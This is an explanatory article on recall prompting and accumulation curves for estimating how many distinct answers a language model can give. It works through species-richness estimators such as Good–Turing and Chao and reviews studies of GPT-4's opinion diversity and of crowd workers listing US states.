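# Recall prompting and saturation: estimating how many different answers a language model can give

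## What the method tries to measure, and the statistics behind it

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance, so it may well give two different answers if asked the same open question twice. Recall prompting is a simple way to find out how many different answers it can give. A person asks for one answer, then for a different one, and keeps asking for new ones while all the earlier answers stay visible to the model.

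Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for a reason to move to the countryside. It might first give clean air, cheaper housing and quiet. By the fifteenth request it may give beekeeping. By the thirtieth it may give "a healthier atmosphere", which restates clean air, so somebody has to decide whether to count it as a different answer.

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct answers found so far against the number of answers generated. It rises steeply at first, when almost every answer is new, and flattens as repeats become more common. Saturation is reached when generating more answers adds few or no new ones. Researchers who use the method hope to use the early part of the curve, perhaps the first thirty or hundred answers, to estimate how many distinct answers the model could give in all, or at least how likely the next one is to be new. Ecologists have worked on the same problem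 since the 1940s, counting species among trapped animals, and the statistics below were largely developed to solve it.

### What there is to count

The output space is the set of distinct answers that a model can give to one prompt under fixed sampling settings, so a model has no single output space. Rewording the prompt changes the set, sometimes for reasons unrelated to meaning. Ecologists recognized the same limit early. In *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943), Corbet warned that insect collections made in one part of the year usually provide little information about other seasons.

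The settings matter as much as the wording. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so the output space of almost any prompt shrinks to one answer. At a high temperature, nearly every string of words has some tiny probability, so the output space is, strictly speaking, enormous and mostly gibberish. A count of all the answers therefore depends heavily on how one treats answers that are possible but will almost never occur.

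The researcher then needs a rule for which outputs count as the same answer. Outputs that count as one answer, however they are worded, form an equivalence class. Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. They counted any distinguishable arrangement of letters as a separate word, so "girl" and "girls" were two words. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, group a model's answers by meaning instead. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a classifier trained to recognise such implications. Neither rule gives the one true count, but the first would find far more classes than the second in the same text.

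### Separate draws and running lists

There are two ways to collect the answers. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt many times, without showing it earlier answers. Recall prompting shows the model its earlier answers and asks for a different one.

In a hypothetical case, a model has exactly 100 distinct answers to a question. Ten are common, with a probability of 9.5% each, and the other ninety share the remaining 5% equally. Independent sampling finds the common answers within a few dozen draws and then mostly repeats them. Any particular rare answer takes 1,800 draws on average to appear, and collecting all ninety takes about 9,100. A perfect recall run, in which the model never repeated itself or stopped early, would finish after 100 answers.

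Recall prompting is more efficient than independent sampling, but it undermines the classical estimators, which depend on repeated answers. Independent samples all come from the same fixed distribution, so the pattern of repeats reflects how the probability is spread. Under recall prompting, each request carries a longer list of earlier answers, so strictly speaking it is a new prompt with its own output space. The probabilities shift at every step, and the request itself suppresses repeats. The estimators fail for the same reason when people list the US states from memory without repeating any. A model may also stop early because it treats the task as complete, or go on and produce answers it would hardly ever have given unprompted.

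Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, proves results for observations that arrive in sets, where the sets are independent of one another but the members within a set are not. His examples include a day's catch of butterflies and a packet of trading cards. Many short lists have this structure if each comes from a fresh conversation and the lists have a maximum length, but a single long list does not.

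### Three meanings of coverage

Writers on this subject often report "coverage", a word with at least three meanings. The earlier imaginary question can illustrate them, at a point when a run has found only the ten common answers.

Coverage by probability is the share of the model's probability that lies on classes already seen. Here it is 95%, so the next independent answer has a 95% chance of falling in one of those classes. Coverage by count is the number of classes already seen divided by richness, the total number of classes. Here it is ten out of a hundred, or 10%. Coverage by probability is the right measure for what users will typically see, and coverage by count is the right one for an inventory of everything the model might produce.

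Problem coverage is used in research on tasks with known solutions, such as mathematics exercises. It is the share of test problems that at least one of k samples solves. If the imaginary question were one of those problems and its correct answer were one of the ninety rare ones, a hundred samples would include that answer only about 5% of the time. The problem would probably count as unsolved even with coverage by probability at 95% or more. If the correct answer were a common one, a few dozen samples would almost certainly solve the problem, although most of the possible answers would still not have appeared.

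The literature on species mixes the first two meanings of "coverage". *Completing Linnaeus's inventory of the Swedish insect fauna* uses the word for the proportion of species found. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, describe a standard formula as the proportion of species represented in a sample, although its inventor, the statistician I. J. Good, defined it as the proportion of the population that those species make up. This slip matters because one way to estimate richness is to divide the number of classes seen by the estimated coverage. In the imaginary case, that gives 10 / 0.95, or about 10.5 classes, when there are 100. The division is valid only if all classes are about equally likely.

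A flattening curve can lead to the same mistake. After 100 independent draws, the imaginary model would have produced about fifteen of its hundred answers on average, with only two or three of them first appearing in the last fifty draws. On a graph, it would seem to have almost run out of new answers, although about 85 remain unseen. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, shows the same effect with K equally likely types, of which n draws find K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n) on average. With K = 100, the first hundred draws find about 63 types and the second hundred about 23 more. About 37 types are therefore still unseen after the first hundred draws, even though new ones are by then appearing at only about a third of the initial rate.

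### The chance that the next answer is new

The remaining calculations use one small data set. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" fifteen times. It answered Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. Some of these answers are plainly wrong, but they still count because the aim here is to count what the model produces.

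The n = 15 answers fall into six classes. Three classes occur exactly once (singletons, f1 = 3), two occur exactly twice (doubletons, f2 = 2), and one occurs eight times (f8 = 1). All other f values are zero.

The missing mass is the probability that the next independent sample falls in a class not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is f1/n, where f1 is the number of classes seen exactly once and n is the number of samples. Here it is 3/15 = 0.20, so the classes already seen cover about 0.80 of the probability.

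The reason is that any of the fifteen answers could have come last. If the last answer had been Saudi Arabia or Iran, it would not have been new, because both appear more than once. Russia, Qatar and Iraq each appear only once, so any of them would have been new. Since three of the fifteen possible last answers would have been new, 3/15 is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next answer will be new.

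*On species richness and rarefaction* sets out the algebra. A class with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all classes gives the expected number of singletons. Dividing this by n gives the sum of p·(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate after n draws therefore equals, on average, the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, whatever the shape of the distribution.

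The argument also explains why the singletons matter so much. Saudi Arabia could have come up eight times or eighty without changing the number of rare answers still unseen. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that abundant species are certain to turn up in a sample, so they carry almost no information about the missing ones. Nearly all of that information comes from the rare species that were observed.

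Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, credited Alan Turing with the central idea behind the formula, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Good also warned that the results apply better the larger f1 is, and here f1 is only three. If singletons arise roughly as independent rare events do, a count of three has a standard error of about 1.7, so the estimate is 0.20, give or take 0.12.

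Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are weaker still. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one such guarantee, that with probability at least 1 − γ the estimate lies within 1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n) of the true value. For 95% confidence and fifteen answers, this margin is 1.37, which guarantees nothing because the quantity being estimated cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes about 2,600 answers. In practice, errors are usually much smaller than this worst case.

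### How many answers remain unseen

A missing mass of 0.20 could belong to one unseen answer or to a thousand. Turning it into a number of classes needs more information, and the statistician Anne Chao found some in the doubletons. Her estimate of the number of unseen classes is

f1² / (2·f2)

which for the oil question is 9/4 = 2.25. Added to the six classes seen, it puts richness at 8.25.

Schmitz and Rahmann give a quick derivation. Suppose every class has the same expected number of appearances in the sample, λ, and that appearances follow the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. Then the ratio of classes seen once to classes never seen should be λ, and the ratio of classes seen twice to classes seen once should be λ/2. The second ratio is observable and equals 2/3 here, so λ is 4/3. Dividing the three classes seen once by 4/3 gives an estimate of 2.25 classes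 never seen.

The formula gives a lower bound because real classes are not equally likely. When expected appearances vary from class to class, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the square of the expected number of singletons is at most twice the expected number of doubletons times the expected number of unseen classes. Unequal probabilities can therefore only raise the true number of unseen classes above the formula's value. This guarantee applies to expected counts, so an estimate from a small sample can still be too high by chance.

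With no doubletons the formula breaks down, because it divides by zero. A bias-corrected form avoids this:

f1·(f1 − 1) / (2·(f2 + 1))

For the oil question, the corrected form gives 3·2/(2·3) = 1. The two versions of the estimator differ by a factor of more than two, and with counts this small there is little reason to prefer either. According to Schmitz and Rahmann, the derivation of the corrected form assumes, among other things, that the classes are alike in abundance, which they often are not.

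No sample can show how far the true richness lies above the lower bound. Efron and Thisted showed this with an imaginary Shakespeare who knew a million extra words, each so rare that he would use it once in a million bodies of work the size of the one he left. Together those words would add about one singleton to the record. Any finite sample is compatible with a large number of such rare classes, so any upper limit on richness requires assumptions about the rarest classes.

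The fifteen oil answers show the same thing on a small scale. To have a truth to test against, Vipulanandan and colleagues assume that the unseen probability is 0.21 and that 21 further answers share it equally. The sample would then have reached 79% of the probability but only six of 27 classes, and Chao's estimate of 8.25 would be far too low. If they had split the same 0.21 among 2,100 answers, coverage by count would have fallen below 1%, and the fifteen answers could not have revealed the difference. Their assumed truth is an illustration and fits the data rather badly. With those probabilities, fifteen draws would turn up about three of the 21 rare answers on average, and would miss all of them, as this sample did, only about 3% of the time.

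Shakespeare's known works, a better test of scale, contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words. He used 14,376 of these once and 4,343 twice. The missing mass is 14,376/884,647, or 1.6%, so a reader of a newly found play would already have met more than 98% of its words, counting repeats. By Chao's formula, Shakespeare nevertheless knew at least 23,800 words that don't appear in these works, and Efron and Thisted, using a more elaborate method, put the lower bound at about 35,000. By their estimate, his known works contain less than half the words he knew.

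Experience with real inventories suggests treating richness estimates with caution until most of the classes have been found. In the Swedish insect study, estimates became reasonably robust only after collectors had found 50 to 60% of the species, and an estimate made at 50% could still be wrong by a factor of 1.9. Researchers who study a language model usually don't know whether they have found that large a share of its answers.

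### How many new answers in the next batch

Eriksson distinguishes how much one *could* discover from how much one *will* discover. The second question is easier to answer and often more useful, since it determines whether another batch of answers is worth collecting.

The statistics behind this method go back to a question about butterflies. Corbet had spent two years trapping them in Malaya and had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in two more years. Fisher found an answer, and in 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin found a simpler one, which alternately adds and subtracts these counts. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) works through the calculation, 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

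For a new batch t times the size of the old one, the estimate is the series

t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …

The alternating signs come from a power series. A class counts as a discovery if it is absent from the first batch and present in the second. If it appears λ times on average in the first batch and tλ times in the second, the probability of this is e^(−λ)·(1 − e^(−tλ)). The second factor expands to tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 and so on. Multiplying by e^(−λ) turns each term into a signed power of t times the probability that the class appears exactly once, twice or three times in the first batch, and so on for later terms. Summed over all classes, these probabilities are the expected values of f1, f2 and f3, and the observed counts can stand in for them.

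For five more answers to the oil question, t is 5/15, or one third, and the series gives 3/3 − 2/9 − 1/6,561, which is 0.78 new classes. The first term, 1, is the expected number of new classes if each of the five answers had a 0.20 chance of being new and no two new answers belonged to the same class. The second term allows for the chance that two of the five belong to the same new class.

Vipulanandan and colleagues print 1.000 for this estimate, which is the first term alone. The difference matters because their proposed small-sample correction starts from this number. They report a corrected value of 1.018, close to the 1.029 that follows from their assumed truth. Starting from 0.78, the same correction gives about 0.80.

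The series becomes unreliable for larger batches. For fifteen more answers, t is 1 and the sum is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the formula predicts no new classes, even though it predicts 0.78 in the first five of those answers. For thirty more answers, t is 2 and the sum is 6 − 8 − 256 = −258. The huge last term comes from Saudi Arabia, which appeared eight times and so contributes t to the eighth power, although it is the class least informative about rare answers. Efron and Thisted call the plain series useless beyond t = 1. Up to t = 1 it is nearly unbiased, and Orlitsky and colleagues put its typical error at no more than the order of t·√n. That is small compared with Shakespeare's 31,534 word types, but for fifteen answers at t = 1 it is about four classes. Forecasts further ahead need a smoothed version that damps the later terms, like the one in the KnowSum study of how many theorems a model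 has learned.

These forecasts assume that the new batch resembles the old one. Efron and Thisted noted that theirs would fail if the newly discovered Shakespeare consisted entirely of business letters. A forecast for a language model likewise fails if the prompt is reworded or the temperature is changed between batches.

### Ten answers against fifteen

The earlier paper by Vipulanandan and colleagues contains a shorter run of the oil question. Its ten answers named the same six countries, Saudi Arabia five times and the others once each. The same formulas give very different results for the two tallies.

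| Estimate | Ten answers (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | Fifteen answers (8, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Unseen classes, Chao | undefined | 2.25 |
| Unseen classes, bias-corrected | 10 | 1 |
| New classes in five more answers | 2.53 | 0.78 |

Five more answers lowered one estimate of the number of unseen classes from ten to one, even though none of them named a new country. The estimate fell because Iran and Kuwait each gained a second mention. Sorting errors affect the same few counts. If a judge had mistaken one of the eight mentions of Saudi Arabia for a separate answer, Chao's figure for the longer run would have been 4 instead of 2.25.

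## Step-by-step recall prompting: how many opinions can GPT-4 give?

In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* (posted 2023, revised 2024), Hayati, Lee and colleagues used a method they call step-by-step recall prompting to look for the point at which a language model runs out of opinions. Most of the results concern GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, but the method is still in use.

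Researchers who study subjective questions, such as whether a remark counts as hate speech, often pay many people for their views, which is slow and expensive. A language model learns from the writing of many people, so it might provide some of that variety for less money. The authors wanted to know how much variety they could get from a model, and they called the largest number of unique opinions it can generate the "saturation point".

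### From one opinion to twenty

The procedure starts with a statement such as "It's okay to have privacy". The model gives one opinion on it, consisting of a stance (agree or disagree), a reason, and a few criteria, which are words or short phrases for the considerations behind the opinion. In the paper's example, the first opinion has the stance "agree" and the criteria "personal boundaries" and "autonomy".

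The researchers then put this opinion back into the prompt and ask for opinions from two different people. The prompt ends where the second opinion should begin, and the model continues from there. In the example, it generates an opinion that disagrees, on the grounds that a lack of privacy can promote transparency and build trust. The researchers then have the model extend the list three opinions at a time, until it has 20. Each prompt includes the existing list and asks for different people's opinions, but doesn't forbid repeats.

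On a measure of how unique the word sequences are, nearly all the scores for GPT-4's opinions were above 0.98, whatever the task. A count by wording would have found almost no repetition, so the researchers counted criteria instead. They had GPT-4 sort the criteria words into clusters with similar meanings, so that "joy" and "happiness" would go in the same cluster, and used the number of clusters to measure diversity. Each cluster is an equivalence class of criteria rather than of whole opinions.

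### What the criteria add

Another reason to ask for criteria was to make the opinions more varied. The researchers reasoned that because people argue from values, a model that first names a value such as "creativity" or "teamwork" may give a wider range of arguments than one that starts writing immediately.

They tested this separately from the recall runs, on 500 statements about social norms and 67 debate claims. They showed the model one worked example with ten opinions, then had it give as many as it could on a new statement, either with criteria or in free form. A second program turned each reason into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers averaged the cosine distance between all pairs of reasons. This distance is zero when two vectors point the same way and grows as the angle between them widens.

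Criteria helped weaker models most. On social norms, they raised the average distance from 0.195 to 0.267 (37%) for GPT-3, but from 0.388 to 0.392 (about 1%) for GPT-4. When people compared sets of opinions from GPT-3.5, the benefit was less clear. A majority of three judges found the criteria-based set more diverse for 58% of the social-norm statements on the agreeing side and 60% on the disagreeing side, but for 37% and 53% of the debate claims.

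Without a worked example, the effect reversed. Asking for criteria then lowered GPT-4's average distance by about 9% on social norms and about 10% on the debate claims. The authors suspect that the request confused the model when it had no example to follow. The recall runs also leave out the worked example and give the model only its own earlier opinions as a guide to the format. There is therefore little reason to think that criteria made GPT-4's opinions more varied in those runs, though they did give the researchers something to count.

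Asked for as many opinions as possible, GPT-4 gave 6.8 on average without a worked example and 9.9 with an example of ten. Llama 3 and GPT-4o also averaged about ten. These averages suggest that the example influenced the number of opinions, although Hayati and colleagues write that it did not, because the models sometimes gave fewer than ten. A model that stops by itself may have reached the usual length for a list rather than run out of opinions.

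### How many clusters GPT-4 produced

The recall runs covered four tasks. For social norms and debate claims, the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. For hate speech, it labelled a remark as hateful or not and gave reasons. For the fourth task, it continued a short story with one sentence and explained the choice. The table gives the number of criteria clusters per item.

| Task | Items | Answers | Median | Maximum |
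|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 200 | Agree | 8 | 17 |
| | | Disagree | 7 | 16 |
| Debate claims | 67 | Agree | 7 | 17 |
| | | Disagree | 7 | 14 |
| Hate speech | 200 | Hate | 4 | 14 |
| | | Not hate | 5 | 16 |
| Story continuations | 200 | All | 20 | 47 |

The authors conclude that the more subjective a task is, the more clusters a model can produce. The low figures for hate speech fit this well. The high figure for stories is harder to compare, because it counts all twenty answers together, whereas the other rows divide them between two sides. GPT-4 gave unequal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing opinions for only 0.5% of the social-norm statements, so the median of eight clusters for agreeing comes from about ten opinions. The median of twenty for stories comes from twenty continuations, so the two tasks are much closer per answer than in the table.

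The even split also means the lists contain no information about how common an opinion is. GPT-4 gave ten reasons against an uncontroversial norm as readily as ten reasons for it.

### Whether the curves level off

The paper's evidence for saturation is curves that plot the average number of clusters against the number of opinions. The curves stop at 20 opinions, and the authors acknowledge that they may not appear to have converged. The authors tried runs of 30, 50 and 100 opinions in a small pilot, but running every combination of settings at those lengths would have cost too much, and they judged that the shorter runs produced enough variety to examine saturation.

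They also reply that whether a longer run would find more clusters depends on the task. For hate speech, they say that no remark produced more than 14 clusters for either label, although the model could give 20 opinions. (Their table shows 16 for "not hate".) For stories, they expect more continuations to produce more clusters.

The hate-speech argument compares the number of opinions with the number of clusters of criteria, which are different units. The twenty opinions are split between two labels, and a single opinion can contain two or three criteria, so there can be more than 20 clusters. In the story task, twenty continuations produced as many as 47. A cluster count below the number of opinions shows that some criteria have recurred, but the accumulation curve can be well below the number of opinions and still be rising, as in the earlier example with 100 equally likely types.

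Averaging over statements can also hide whether the number of clusters has levelled off for each one. Suppose that half the statements reach four clusters after a few opinions and stay there, while the other half gain a cluster with every new opinion and have reached twelve. The average is eight and rising at half the speed of the second group, which describes neither group. An average can also look almost flat while a few statements are still producing new clusters. The wide gap between the medians and the maximums in the table suggests that statements differ a great deal. Showing a plateau therefore requires checking each statement separately, in runs that continue for some time after the last new cluster.

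Later work used much longer runs, on a task where it is easier to judge whether two answers are the same. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession, such as a chemist or poet, and repeated each request for 100 rounds. In each round, they started a new conversation, listed the people already named, and told the model to avoid them.

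Gemini 3 averaged 88 valid names, so a run that stopped at 20 would have found less than a quarter of them. For some prompts even 100 rounds were too few. When asked for a composer's biography, Gemini 3 named 100 different composers in 100 rounds. The small models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 averaged 26 and 31, so a run of 20 would have come much closer to their totals. There may well be more famous composers than reasons to value privacy, so these figures don't directly measure how many opinions a model can give, but they show that models with very different limits can look alike after 20 answers.

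A round without a new answer is weak evidence of saturation too. Across all the models, 22% of rounds added no new name, mostly because the model repeated one it had been told to avoid. These failures became more common as the runs went on, but many runs later produced new names. The number of names also depended on the kind of text requested. GPT-4o named 86 valid chemists when it wrote articles but only 5 when it wrote stories, perhaps because a story doesn't need a real chemist.

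### Counting criteria in place of opinions

Even if the curve of criteria clusters went flat, a model might still produce new opinions, because different opinions can share a criterion. For example, one argument for privacy is that children trust parents who knock before entering, and another is that employees distrust a manager who reads their messages. Both could fall under the criterion "trust". Conversely, a single opinion with three unusual criteria adds three clusters at once.

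The sorting also introduces errors. Hayati and colleagues had two people inspect 1,159 clusters from 100 statements. On average the annotators accepted 81% of the clusters as groups of words with similar meanings, and agreed with each other 89% of the time. The rejected clusters included one that joined "distractions" with "concentration" and another that joined "mental health" with "physical health" and "long-term healing".

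The annotators judged only whether the words inside each cluster belonged together, so they could notice when GPT-4 had merged two ideas but not when it had split one idea across two clusters. False merges lower the count and false splits raise it, so the 81% does not show how far off the totals are, or in which direction. The instructions to GPT-4 may have encouraged merging, since one of the sample answers in the prompt groups "acceptance" with "security" and "safety". *NoveltyBench* (2025) later trained a separate model to judge whether two answers are the same.

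Criteria recur within a list, so one could count the clusters that appear once or twice and apply the estimators from the previous section. But the result would be hard to trust because the draws were not independent. The opinions themselves are even less useful, because one cannot estimate richness from a single list without repeats.

### GPT-4 against crowd workers

For comparison with the model's totals, the researchers hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write opinions on 100 of the social-norm statements and all 67 debate claims. Whatever their own view, the workers had to give at least three reasons for agreeing and three for disagreeing, and could earn a bonus for good additional ones. GPT-4 then picked out the criteria in each opinion and clustered them as before. These are the average numbers of clusters per statement.

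| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.17 | 8.14 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.04 | 7.91 |
| Debate claims, agree | 10.56 | 7.86 |
| Debate claims, disagree | 11.00 | 8.30 |

People are ahead of GPT-4 in every row. But the paper also reports that one person tends to produce fewer clusters than GPT-4, and that it takes two people to match it.

The two results are consistent if the averages in the table pool several people's answers. Judging by the number of participants, they seem to pool three. Each worker received a batch of five statements, so the 100 social-norm statements make 20 batches and the 67 debate claims make 14. Three workers per batch comes to 60 and 42 people, which are the numbers who took part. If the averages do pool three people, then one person gives fewer answers than GPT-4, two give about as many, and three give more. This is in effect an accumulation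 curve with people instead of answers on the horizontal axis.

However, this comparison uses lists of different lengths. GPT-4 gave about ten opinions on each side of a social-norm statement, while each worker had to give only three. Two workers together had to give at least six and three workers at least nine, so people overtook GPT-4 at about the point where they had written as much as it had. Workers were paid $2 per batch, or under seven cents for each required opinion, and one who stopped at three may have had more to say. The finding that two people equal GPT-4 therefore partly reflects how much each person was asked to write.

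Ecologists compare samples of unequal size by rarefaction, drawing random subsets of equal size from each sample and comparing those. The same method would show whether ten human opinions contain more criteria than ten from GPT-4.

It would not remove the difference in how the criteria arose. GPT-4 stated its own criteria as it wrote, but it had to infer other people's from their sentences, and it can find more of them in a long answer. One human reason printed in the paper, on whether parents are to blame when a child struggles at school, mentions poverty, a lack of resources and unstable homes. The paper lists this reason among the agreeing opinions, although the reason argues against blaming parents. A few answers like this could raise the human count without adding an opinion that agrees.

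Models and people can also give similar numbers of criteria but different ones. When the authors compared the most frequent criteria, GPT-4 matched the human ones about 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. Llama 3 and Mixtral matched them 26 to 30% of the time. People appealed most often to trust when they agreed with a statement and to personal growth when they disagreed, while the models leaned towards freedom and autonomy when they disagreed. The authors add that using GPT-4 to extract the human criteria may have shifted the wording towards its own vocabulary, and that most of the workers were white and had a bachelor's degree. They left a comparison with real survey data to future work.

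*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) examines which views appear in book reviews, as well as how many. It groups the perspectives in human reviews into clusters and measures the share of these clusters that another set of reviews covers. Model-written reviews covered between 28% and 52%, depending on the model and the prompt, while a set of human reviews covered 97.6%. A model can therefore produce as many criteria as a few crowd workers and still miss many of the views that people express.

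### What follow-up questions add in newer models

Other researchers soon adopted step-by-step recall to make answers more varied, without looking for a limit. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models to name people in various professions and used three rounds of recall as one baseline. Asking in several languages, with matching cultural cues, produced a wider mix of nationalities, ethnicities and regions. They left recall out of their multiple-choice questions about social norms because asking for a different answer would force the model to contradict its first one. For a similar reason, "opinion" may be the wrong word for what the earlier study counted. GPT-4 wrote its tenth objection to privacy because it was asked for more, and it may never have written anything similar otherwise.

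*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) provides the most systematic recent evidence. It tests seven models from seven companies, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5, on 100 open-ended questions from real users. The study uses a factorial design, which varies two factors in combination to separate their effects. The first factor is how much the prompt tells the model about a person whose viewpoint it should take, from nothing to a 150-word biography. The second is the form of the exchange. The model answers once, answers and then responds to two follow-up questions, or takes part in a discussion among five simulated people.

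Multi-turn self-prompting, the version with follow-up questions, closely resembles step-by-step recall. After its first answer, the model gets two more prompts for further opinions on the topic, each with the whole conversation in view. Another model then splits every answer into single opinions, and a clustering program groups opinions whose vectors are similar enough. The totals count clusters of opinions rather than of criteria, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's.

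Follow-up questions produced more varied opinions. With no persona in the prompt, twenty separate answers from DeepSeek contained an average of 328 opinions per question, in 114 clusters. Five three-turn conversations contained 317 opinions in 218 clusters. The other five models tested both ways also produced more clusters from fewer opinions with follow-ups, though the gain for Llama 4 was small, from 75 clusters to 81. This comparison excludes GPT-5.4-mini, which was tested in only 9 of the 19 main conditions because of cost.

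Another of Yao's measures seems to show saturation after a single turn. It is the average distance between all pairs of opinions, and the first turn alone reached about 90 to 97% of its final value. Later turns nevertheless went on adding opinions. The two findings are compatible because an average distance is a poor guide to the number of classes. Suppose, for simplicity, that two opinions are at distance 0 if they belong to the same cluster and at distance 1 otherwise, and that there are K equally common clusters. Two random opinions then share a cluster with probability 1/K, and the average distance is

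1 − 1/K

This gives 0.90 for ten clusters and 0.99 for a hundred. The first ten clusters would account for 91% of the final distance but only a tenth of the clusters. A researcher who tracked only the distance would stop far too early.

The cluster counts don't suggest that DeepSeek was running out of opinions. If 317 opinions fall into 218 clusters, at least 119 clusters must contain only one opinion, because only 99 opinions remain after each cluster gets one. So many singletons would normally suggest a large missing mass, but opinions from one conversation are not independent, and a strict clustering rule also creates singletons. Similarly, when Yao randomly split the opinions from the separate answers into two halves, about 29% of the clusters in one half had no close match in the other. If either half had nearly exhausted the output space, the two would have contained almost the same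 clusters.

The totals also depend heavily on how similar two opinions must be to count as one. For the same DeepSeek answers, the average number of clusters rises from 61 under the loosest rule Yao tried to 183 under the strictest. The ranking of the main conditions changes less than the counts do, so the study is better evidence about which prompts produce more variety than about how many opinions a model has.

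Explicit requests for something new did not help much. In an additional experiment with the group discussions, Yao told the simulated people in the later rounds to contribute a position, reason or condition that nobody had yet expressed. This produced 80 opinions per question, compared with 72 under a neutral instruction. In samples of equal size, however, the number of clusters stayed at 57 and the average distance fell. Yao suggests that the instruction tied later turns to points already made, so the simulated people added caveats and conditions to existing positions. Lists of opinions from a single model may have the same problem, since every request for a different answer includes the earlier answers.

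Changing the setting produced more varied answers. One sentence giving the model an occupation, such as elementary school teacher, increased the average distance about two and a half times as much as the best of the simple alternatives, which included a higher temperature and a request to consider diverse perspectives. The form of the exchange also affected which answers appeared. On average, 79% of the clusters from either the follow-up conversations or the group discussions had no close match in the other, compared with 29% when a single set of answers was randomly split in half. So a list that levels off under one prompt has at most reached the limit of that prompt.

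## Lists without repeats: crowd workers naming the US states

In *Getting It All from the Crowd*, Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012) asked crowd workers to name the 50 US states, so they knew the true total. Hayati and colleagues had no true total to compare their curves with, because nobody knows how many opinions GPT-4 could have given. People rarely repeat themselves when they list things, which causes the same statistical problem as recall prompting.

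### A cent per state

An ordinary database can find the total number of records in a table by counting them. The researchers worked with CrowdDB, which can also request missing records from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so counting the stored records does not show whether the list is complete. They therefore borrowed the ecologists' methods, plotting the accumulation curve and using an estimate of the total to calculate coverage by count.

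Each task paid one cent for one item, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked. The researchers collected the US states nine times, the members of the United Nations (192 by their count) five times, and ice cream flavours once. They cleaned the answers by hand, so differences in spelling and wording caused little trouble.

Their preferred estimator, Chao92, starts by dividing the number of distinct answers, c, by the Good–Turing estimate of coverage by probability, C. It then adds a term for uneven popularity:

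c/C + (n·(1 − C)/C)·γ²

Here n is the number of answers and γ is the estimated coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the classes' probabilities divided by their mean. If all classes are equally likely, γ is zero and the second term disappears.

The estimate of the number of states settled close to 50 after about 150 answers, before the workers had named them all. Naming all 50 took 225 answers on average, the same as would be expected from independent draws if every state were equally likely (50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50)). Workers favoured California, New York and a few others, which should have increased the number of answers needed, but this may have been roughly offset by their tendency to avoid repeating themselves.

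Short-range forecasts also worked well for the states. After 150 answers, a formula based on coverage predicted 3.4 new states in the next hundred, and the workers gave 3.5 on average. The formula was less accurate for ice cream flavours. After 1,000 answers, it predicted 35 new flavours in the next 200, but the workers gave 55. The estimated total for flavours never stabilised, and γ was 5.84, compared with 0.53 for the states. For sets like this one, the authors recommend estimating how many new answers the next batch will contain instead of the size of the whole set.

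### Why the number of workers matters

A worker who has entered Texas will rarely enter it again, so Texas usually appears twice in the data only if two workers name it. The classical formulas, however, assume that each answer is drawn independently.

To illustrate the effect, suppose all 50 states are equally likely and a researcher collects 50 answers from workers who each list states at random without repeating any. The table gives the average counts and the Chao92 estimate calculated from them.

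| Workers | Answers each | States found | Singletons | Estimated missing mass | True missing mass | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 51 |
| 10 | 5 | 32.6 | 19.4 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 53 |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 | infinite |

As the number of workers falls, they find more states, but the estimate gets worse. Results with ten workers are already close to those from fifty independent draws. This agrees with a simulation by Trushkowsky and colleagues, who found little effect with more than nine or ten workers.

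In real crowds, however, most workers submit a few answers and a few submit a great many. The paper calls the very active ones "streakers". A streaker can add a series of items that nobody else has named yet, which sharply raises the number of singletons and therefore the estimated total. This happened in several of the UN runs. It had little effect on the estimates for the states, perhaps because other workers soon named the same ones.

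One of the two corrections tried caps each worker's answers at the average number submitted by the ten most active workers, but never removes more than 40% of anyone's answers. If those ten averaged 40 answers and one of them gave 100, the cap alone would remove 60 of that worker's answers, but the 40% limit reduces that to 40.

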